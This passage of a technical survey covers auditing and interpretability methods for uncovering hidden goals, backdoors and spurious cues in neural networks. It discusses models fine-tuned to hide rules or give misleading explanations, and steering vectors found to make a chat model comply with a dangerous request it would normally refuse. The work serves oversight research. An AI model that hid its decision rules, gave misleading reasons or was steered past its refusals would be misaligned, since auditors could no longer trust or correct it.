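4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code contained a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and the model wrongly took "max" to be the largest number the function could return. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

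Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it shifted the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the second model picked for testing. To prevent leaks, the model that described each edit wasn't given the result, and to rule out flukes, the researchers dropped edits whose effect didn't reproduce. They balanced true and false claims before the last checks, and the final set of 1,294 claims about Gemma was still close to even, so always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be right only about half the time.

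The predictor, another language model, saw the original conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (a model that describes activations in words). The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

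| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model and when the researchers restored all the claims they had filtered out.

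The tools influenced the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus answered more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

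A strong predictor can score above 0.8 on this kind of test from the conversation alone, so an explanation deserves credit only for the accuracy it adds. A correct explanation can still fail because it says nothing about the particular edit in a claim, or because the predictor is too weak to apply it. The same explanation may also score well with one predictor and badly with another. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations made weak predictors more accurate and strong ones less accurate, because the strong ones trusted details that were confidently stated but wrong.

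The method would suit the maze agent fairly well. A claim might be that moving the cheese next to the point where the routes separate would change where the mouse ends up. Someone who believes the mouse always seeks the cheese would judge nearly every such claim true, and someone who believes it always seeks the corner would judge them all false. With equal numbers of true and false claims, both would score close to 50%. The auditors shouldn't see the claims before they submit their descriptions of the goal, because the claims would give away the distribution shift. A separate predictor can then apply the descriptions to the claims.

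Karvonen and colleagues didn't let their predictors edit prompts or change activations, because a predictor that could might simply run the experiment instead of predicting its result. This excluded patching and steering, which produced most of the causal evidence about the maze agent, so the negative result covers only tools that read activations. The researchers also note that anyone who can run the model could test the predictions directly. Interpretability would be most valuable for questions that nobody can check this way, and counterfactual prediction can't score answers to those questions.

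## Methods that start without a hypothesis

An auditor has to propose a candidate goal before anyone can score the answer. Probes and patching can't supply one, because a researcher has to choose a concept before using them. Hypothesis-free methods produce a list of features, words or behaviours, which the auditor searches for something suspicious. Someone still has to choose the inputs, the layer and sometimes a second model for comparison, and those choices limit what can appear on the list.

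### Splitting activations into features

A network usually has to represent more quantities than a layer has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores them as overlapping directions in activation space. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives an example from a robot controller, where one quantity, such as the gripper's next action, is spread over several units and each unit mixes parts of many quantities.

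A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate these quantities. Researchers run the original network on many inputs and save the activations $x$ from one layer. They then train an encoder $f$, which turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder $g$, which rebuilds $x$ from that list. The training objective in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) is

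$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer numbers above zero for a given input. Each position in the long list is a feature with its own direction. A person or a language model then labels each feature from the inputs that activate it most. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknowns, counts a feature as interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

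Researchers don't name a target while training an SAE, but their choice of inputs affects which features it learns. An SAE trained on ordinary game levels is unlikely to learn a feature for something that matters only on unusual ones. Features are also hard to label correctly when two things always occur together. If the coin in CoinRun always lies beside a wall, the top examples for a wall feature will all contain a coin, and many people would label it "coin".

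Researchers also need a way to choose among thousands of features. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 500 runs of a robot controller, allowing 64 to be active at once, and looked for features associated with success or failure. This filter is sensible, but it requires someone to define failure first. An agent with a proxy goal succeeds on its training levels, so the filter wouldn't separate the proxy from the intended goal on those levels.

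### Subtracting an earlier version of the model

Researchers often give a language model an unusual behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Model diffing compares the model before and after fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple version of this:

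1. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).
3. They inserted each average difference into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and listed the tokens it was most likely to produce.
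4. They added a scaled-up difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday prompts, and read the answers.

One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The top ten tokens from its difference on random web text included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

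The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts about cake baking and some on bad medical advice. An AI agent received the tokens and the steered answers, could send five prompts to both models, and then described what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agents had no hint about the subject, although their instructions mentioned that behaviours might be subtle or hidden.

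These results are probably too good to carry over to ordinary models. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its own fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. For one model, the mixing also weakened the false belief, which may explain part of the drop in grades. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant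 left little or no detectable trace.

A blind test with narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be easier than it looks, because the auditor can find the topic of the training data without finding the fault. Comparing two models also reveals only what changed between them, so a proxy goal that both have would not show up. Choosing the reference model therefore requires a hypothesis about which model lacks the goal, although the method tolerates some error in that choice. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the models from before chat training, their agents did about as well on the five false facts they tested.

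Crosscoders, a variant of SAEs, are a more elaborate version of model diffing. They can find features present in only one of two models.

### Searching for directions that change behaviour

The steering vectors in the maze study came from pairs of mazes that the researchers had designed. Turner later mentored a project that looked for such vectors without any pairs. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024), the search starts from a random vector $v$ of fixed length $R$. The program adds it to an early layer and adjusts it to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

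$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=R}\ \sum_t \lVert z_t(v)-z_t(0)\rVert,$$

where $z_t(v)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$ with the vector added and $z_t(0)$ is the activation without it. Different random starts lead to different vectors. The researcher then reads what the model writes with each vector in place.

The method assumes that if a small push has a large effect later in the network, it must lie along a direction the network uses. Random vectors of the same length mostly changed only the wording of an answer, if they changed anything, so the learned vectors do seem to be special. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic problem, made a small model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. The search also exposed a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) using a single prompt that didn't contain the trigger, but it did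 not find subtler backdoors.

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained 32 vectors on one dangerous request that a chat model would normally refuse. Most only reworded the refusal. Of the four interesting ones, one made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, another as part of Minecraft, and two made it willing to comply. The Minecraft vector also turned a question about taming a cat into one about the game, so its effect generalized beyond the training prompt.

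An auditor would therefore have to read many dull answers to find a few useful ones. To encourage variety, the search in that experiment also kept each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones, but this doesn't guarantee that the vectors have different effects. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* used the same search to find one vector that made a model write code, then found hundreds more at right angles to it with similar effects.

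Most of the hypothesis is in the choice of prompt. A researcher who chooses a request the model should refuse already suspects that its refusals might fail. The length $R$ also matters, because vectors that are too short do nothing and vectors that are too long produce gibberish. A successful push shows only what the model can be made to do. For example, nearly any network that can navigate a maze can probably be pushed towards the bottom left, even if reaching the bottom left isn't its goal.

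### Gradient attribution

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes as an input changes. For a model that answers yes or no, researchers take the difference between its scores for the two answers, $\Delta = \text{score}_{\text{yes}}-\text{score}_{\text{no}}$. Each token $t$ enters the network as a vector $e_t$, and its importance is

$$s_t=\left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert_2.$$

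Summing the token scores in each part of the prompt ranks the parts by their influence on that decision. Relevance patching (RelP) modifies the backward calculation through the layers and produces the same kind of score.

Someone has to choose which output to explain and how to divide the input into parts. If a model answers only yes or no, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is an obvious choice, but for an agent with several possible moves, there are many comparisons to choose from. A gradient measures the effect of very small changes to the input. If a model rejects any car above $20,000, slightly changing a price of $60,000 may not affect the output, even though the price decided the answer.

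### Models that describe activations in words

To make an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model they wanted to study. They run the target model on a prompt and save activations from the middle layer. They then write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each saved activation $v_i$. Early in the oracle's own processing, they add the saved activation at the matching placeholder, rescaled to fit:

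$$h_i' = h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation that the oracle would have had there anyway. The oracle then answers the question in words.

The oracle learned to do this from about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions the target model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the passage that produced the activations. It never saw activations from a fine-tuned model during training, but the researchers then used it on fine-tuned models.

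In one test, 20 models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. But the question specified what kind of secret to look for. The researchers wrote two questions by hand for each such task and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. This is level 1 at best on the 0-to-3 blinding scale, because the researchers already knew there was a secret word when they wrote the questions.

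They also asked the oracle a much more open question that didn't contain the hypothesis, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" This method needed the original model as a reference, because the oracle was given the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. An agent that read the answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as an agent using the method of Minder and colleagues.

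Oracles often guess wrong and give no sign of doubt, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another difficulty, text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the text behind an activation and answer from that, which reveals nothing that reading the text wouldn't. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave each model only a person's name. The open-weight models' oracles then correctly answered about 14% of questions about the person, such as their favourite food, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So some of what the oracles report comes from inside the model rather than from the text, though they missed most of the facts.

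### What the model would have said anyway

All these methods can appear to succeed because a model reveals the answer in what it says, even if the interpretability tools contribute nothing. Minder and colleagues trained some of their models to play the word-guessing game, and agents without access to the models' internals did very well on them because the models said they were playing it. If researchers had tested an agent with an internal tool only on those models, they might have credited the tool for the agent's success. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. Pando, their benchmark of models with hidden decision rules, addresses it by controlling what the models say about themselves.

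They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each model decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or break a safety policy, using its own random rule based on one to four of the ten fields in a case. There were 20 models for each combination of subject, number of fields and explanation condition. They included only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation cases.

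The explanation conditions differ in what the models learned to add to their answers:

- **No explanation:** the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **Faithful:** it also learned to give the true reason, such as "because logging is off".
- **Misleading:** it learned to give a reason from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one.

The auditor, GPT-5.1, received ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those cases, and wrote a rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 other cases. Everything but the tool output stayed the same, so a difference in accuracy should come from the tool. One tool was the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting its reply with its answer and the word "because".

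| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

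When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens converts activations at each layer into the words they would produce if processing stopped there, and circuit tracing follows influence from feature to feature through the network. Circuit tracing did slightly worse than no tool in two of the three conditions.

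The gains from gradients are small compared with the uncertainty. The 90% intervals for RelP and for no tool don't overlap when there is no explanation, but they overlap slightly when the explanations are misleading. RelP helped much more when the auditor had only three observed decisions, raising accuracy by about 10 points in both conditions.

### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Write $\text{Acc}^\star$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information listed. Then

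$$0\le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the new decision to someone who already has everything else. The best possible accuracy doesn't change when $I$ is zero, and it can rise by at most 10 percentage points when $I$ is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits).

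The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the more probable answer. Its accuracy is therefore one half plus the average distance of that answer's probability from one half. Extra information can improve accuracy only by changing this probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can change it.

This limit applies to perfect predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A real auditor can gain from a tool that contains no new information, because the tool draws attention to something already visible in the ten decisions. A further comparison suggests that this may have happened. The researchers wrote a program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten observed decisions and combined the votes of the rest. The program was given the kind of rule to expect but no information about the model's internals.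 It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones. The second score is almost level with RelP's.

So some of the apparent value of looking inside the model could come from making better use of the observed behaviour. Gradients were still clearly better at identifying which fields mattered. Without explanations, the average F1 was 78.4% with RelP, 68.0% for the tree program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with no tool.

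### Why most of the tools failed

One of the car models had a very simple rule, to buy the car if it is used. For a used BMW, RelP gave condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price with 6.82 and year with 4.80. Colour came last with 0.91. Condition scored only slightly higher than price for this car, but the auditor also saw averages over ten cars.

The other tools produced a lot of text about the same car, but little of it concerned the rule. The logit lens showed "yes" emerging in the later layers, but the auditor already knew that was the model's answer. The SAE features with the largest gradients in the final layer had labels such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". When the researchers kept only features whose labels contained car-related words, some labels mentioned condition, but others mentioned the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. The auditor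 couldn't tell which features affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues explain this as a difference between representing a task and computing a decision. A model that reads a description of a car represents the car's brand, colour and price whether or not its rule uses them. To measure this difference, they used each tool's output to score every field, then calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by which field was scored, and how much more was explained by whether the rule used that field. They did this for the car models, using the five fields that take one of two values.

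| Tool | Variation due to which field it is | Additional variation due to whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, most active | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, weighted for rarity | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The labels of SAE features weighted for rarity mentioned "condition" about 110 times per case when the rule ignored it and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned "color", whether or not the rule used it. An auditor who counted mentions would nearly always suspect condition, even when the rule ignored it, because the word is common in feature labels.

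The explanation fits the results well, but the comparison gave gradients some help. The researchers added up gradient scores by field for the auditor and told it that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. Giving the auditor logit lens scores for each field didn't work, so the format alone doesn't explain the gradients' success. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. Its best version beat RelP by only one or two points, and none of its discarded attempts, some of which used SAE features, found a new kind of useful signal.

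Pando didn't include model diffing, steering searches or activation oracles. Diffing would probably reveal that a model had learned about buying cars, since every training example shares that topic. It's harder to see how an average difference would reveal that the model buys only used cars. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tested counterfactual predictions, activation oracles did no better than simply reading the conversation.

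The benchmark also makes the auditor's job easier. The ten fields have names, so the auditor starts with a complete list of candidates, and the fields vary independently, so enough decisions would identify the rule. In the environments that produce proxy goals, the relevant features don't vary independently and the auditor has no such list.

### Agents with no earlier version and no language

A game-playing agent usually starts from random weights and learns everything in one training run, so subtracting the untrained network would leave every skill the agent has, including walking and avoiding walls. An earlier checkpoint from the same run might be a more useful baseline, but only if the agent learned the proxy goal after its other skills.

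Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with different cheese regions. Subtracting one network's activations directly from another's would make little sense, because networks trained from different random starts generally don't store the same thing in the same channel. A researcher could instead train one agent a bit longer on levels with many things rearranged at random, then compare it with the original. The change might show what the agent had to unlearn. That would require rearranging the feature that matters, such as the position of the cheese, and having a reliable reward for the new levels.

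Activation oracles are even harder to transfer, because a maze network can't answer questions. Researchers could train a language model to read the maze network's activations, but they would need examples with correct answers. On the training levels, "it is going to the cheese" and "it is going to the top right" would usually both be correct, so an oracle trained there could learn to always answer with the intended goal.

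SAEs can be used on networks that don't process language, and several teams have tried them on networks that act or plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a reinforcement-learning agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle game. The SAE had some interpretable features, but each was already visible in a single channel, and its features for actions scored 5.9% lower in F1 on average than the channels did. Similarly, channel 55 in the maze agent tracked the cheese by itself. In small convolutional networks, looking through the channels may work as well as training an SAE.

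*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) shows a difficulty with comparing features across inputs. To find the features that represent a connection between two squares, the researchers first compared mazes with and without the connection. But adding a connection can also change the best path, so features for the path could change too. They then used decision trees to match features to connections, which required knowing where the connections were.

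More recent attempts also rely on concepts that people supply. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that chooses shapes and buckets in a game, and trains an SAE to predict the agent's action scores as well as reconstruct its activations. This could help with the problem in Pando, because a feature has to be useful for predicting what the agent does. But the paper evaluates the features against concepts defined beforehand, such as the selected shape.

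*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) comes closer to an open search because the researchers don't choose a target behaviour first. They extract events from recordings of robots whose controllers take camera images and a written instruction, then score SAE features against those events. A similar approach might work for a maze agent, although somebody would have to decide what counts as an event. "Reaches a dead end" is easy to define, but an auditor would have to think of "enters the top-right region" before including it.

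The two remaining methods don't need an earlier model or language. In a steering search, the auditor could look for small changes to an early layer's activations that cause large changes in a later layer, and watch where the mouse goes. If one change consistently sent the mouse to the top right, the auditor would have a candidate goal that nobody had to suggest. They would still have to show that the unsteered agent has the same tendency, for example by watching it play with the cheese elsewhere.

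Gradients can be useful even on the training levels, where behaviour can't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the wall. The two occupy different pixels, so an auditor can measure how much each affects the choice to move right. Under the limit from Pando, internal access can help most in cases like this. But an agent that has only learned to move right might depend very little on either object, and its gradients could be scattered over obstacles and background. The highest-scoring parts of an image can also suggest the wrong goal, as the saliency maps from the maze agent showed.

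## Tests with unknown spurious cues in image classifiers

An image classifier can learn a proxy in much the same way as the CoinRun agent did. If every X-ray of a diseased knee in the training set carries one hospital's tag, a network can label those images correctly by detecting the tag, and its training score won't reveal that it isn't detecting the disease. The tag is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Researchers usually add the cue themselves so that they have an answer key, but the network learns to use it through ordinary training because it helps predict the label. These tests are therefore closer to the problem of proxy goals than tests with trojans, in which an attacker trains the network to respond to a secret trigger.

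### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds with no animal in them, the network gave 97% of them the label of the matching animal, so it had learned to use the background.

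The researchers tested 15 feature attribution methods, which produce heat maps like the saliency maps from the maze agent. They compared the heat maps with an ideal map that credited only the background, using an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. With a more lenient ideal map, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

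They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. Median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the second model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. A model that relies on a proxy makes no such mistakes on images like those in its training set.

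The correct answer in this experiment is open to dispute. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on these images can also do well on the animals alone. If so, a map that highlights only the background isn't necessarily correct.

### A cue the user does not suspect

The 2020 experiment scored the maps against a cue the researchers already had in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user has no cue in mind. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each training set, they added a cue to the images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background, which is harder to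 see than the other two.

To check that a network $f$ relied on cue $c$ for class $j$, they took images that it had assigned to other classes and added the cue:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x+c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big).$$

They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared heat maps from four attribution methods. The table gives the range of average similarities across the methods and the three tasks.

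| What they compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue: the spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown cue: the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm: the spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

A high score is good in the first row and bad in the other two. Someone who knows about the tag and examines a tagged image will usually see it highlighted, but the methods mostly fail to highlight the blur even when the user knows about it. The evidence on blur is less secure than it looks, because for the hand X-rays, another table in the appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92, rather than the 0.13 to 0.21 here, for what appears to be the same comparison.

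Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. Their results support this poorly. Three of the four methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, which they would call weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ, even on images with no tag. But two normal models might also produce different maps, and a user with only one model has no other maps to compare with.

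The false alarms are harder to dismiss. Maps from normal models also highlighted the tag, although those models didn't use it. With plain gradients on dog breeds, the normal model's maps resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found that some attribution methods tend to mark unimportant features as important.

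The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When someone tested for the cue itself, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms. When nobody tested for the cue, the scores for other concepts, such as the wrist bones, did not reveal it. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. They returned many tagged images for a tagged X-ray, but the user first had to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the results had in common.

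### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study in which 200 people rated dog-breed models for deployment, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious cues. Those not told were at level 3 on the blinding scale. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
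|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only when they knew about possible cues and had TCAV. With heat maps or TCAV, uninformed participants gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the spurious model a 3. Without explanations, they gave both models a 4. The explanations seem to have made these participants a bit more doubtful without convincing them that anything was wrong.

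A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of what someone has discovered. In pilot studies, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found that people would deploy a model even when they knew it was biased (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022). A participant in the study by Adebayo and colleagues could have spotted the cue and still given a 3, or given a 2 for an unrelated reason. A blind identification test would instead ask participants to name the cue.

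### Features that must decide the label

To be certain which feature a network used, Zhou and colleagues randomly relabelled photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered the images that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, shifting the colours or blurring part of the picture. A network that ignores the alteration would be right half the time on average. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy is below 1 in $10^{40}$.

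Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95%. For these, the researchers calculated the share of a map's total score that fell inside the region $F$ that the alteration could affect:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, and a random map would get 40%.

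The methods were often better at showing that a network had responded to a watermark than to the absence of one. They generally did no better when alterations were more visible, except for SHAP with watermarks. The difference between visible and hardly visible cues may therefore depend more on the method and the cue than the 2022 results suggest.

Coin-flip labels make the answer key reliable, but they also make the test less like goal misgeneralization, because the network has no intended feature to learn. In CoinRun, both the coin and the right-hand end of the level predicted reward. The X-ray experiments preserve that ambiguity, because the bones in the tagged images still indicate the child's age.

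### The viewer supplies the reason

A heat map shows where a model's output is sensitive to the image, and the viewer has to infer why. An engineer who sees bright finger joints on a hand X-ray may conclude that the model judges age from bones, as a doctor would. If the X-ray has no tag, nothing in the picture contradicts this. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the assumption that a network uses a highlighted object as a person would as confirmation bias. According to *ExSum* (2022), people also turn explanations of single images into general claims about a model. The engineer may therefore trust the model on X-rays from every hospital after checking a few from one.

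Even an attribution map of the right image may not identify the cue. If the map highlights the background around a dog, the classifier could be relying on the blur, the scenery, the colours or the dog's outline, which occupy many of the same pixels. A second attribution method may not resolve the ambiguity either. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

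The unknown-cue measure is pessimistic because it assumes that the engineer sees only untagged images. Anyone who looked through the training set would find a tag on every X-ray in the affected age group. But an engineer can see a cue without suspecting that the model relies on it, as Hilton and colleagues' work on CoinRun illustrates.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about a cue even if people can't perceive that information. For each of three cues, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a second network to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on new models. It was right 72–83% of the time with heat maps and 80–89% with influential training examples, compared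 with 50% for guessing. Heat maps were very informative even when the image lacked the cue, provided that it came from the affected class.

This supports the less pessimistic reading of the 2022 heat-map scores. But the second network had learned from 70 models with that exact cue and 70 without it. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such collection, and would learn from the second network only that the model relies on a spurious cue, not which one.

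Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could identify which features a classifier used. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differed in leg position, and made colour and block shape partly predictive as well. In a preregistered study, 240 people judged whether each of five listed attributes affected the classifier's predictions. Among the 192 whose answers passed quality checks, those who saw automatically discovered concepts were right 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output were right 81% of the time.

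Participants scored 85% with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to alter the output. This was not significantly better than with the grid. The counterfactual images did help with the colour cue, which 82% of participants judged correctly, compared with 59% using the grid, but they also led more people to think that the irrelevant background mattered. Participants only had to recognise the relevant cues, so the study did not test whether they could name them unprompted.

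### Automated searches for cues

Automated methods are meant to find a cue without a person having to think of it first. ACE, an early one, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts, so it can't propose a cue that never appears as a segment. Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation step in 2022 and found that it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

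Newer methods use the internal features of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes tracing how features feed into one another and disabling the spurious one, which made the model rely on it less with little loss of accuracy. The researchers tested seven classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Others had already reported the spurious cues for these classes, and the researchers examined images that contained them, so the test is at level 0.

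*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically searches a network of concepts for those that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased images. One of its two examples is the freight-car class, which researchers already knew was associated with graffiti. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) instead removes parts of the input one at a time. It reports that networks with the same architecture can rely on spurious cues to substantially different degrees depending on how they were trained, so an auditor can't safely assume that a cue used by one network is also used by another.

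Many earlier methods search for groups of images on which a classifier does badly, so they miss a proxy that works throughout the available data. *SPELUNKA* (2026) would avoid this problem because it aims to find and label unexpected associations in image-text models without specifying a classification task.

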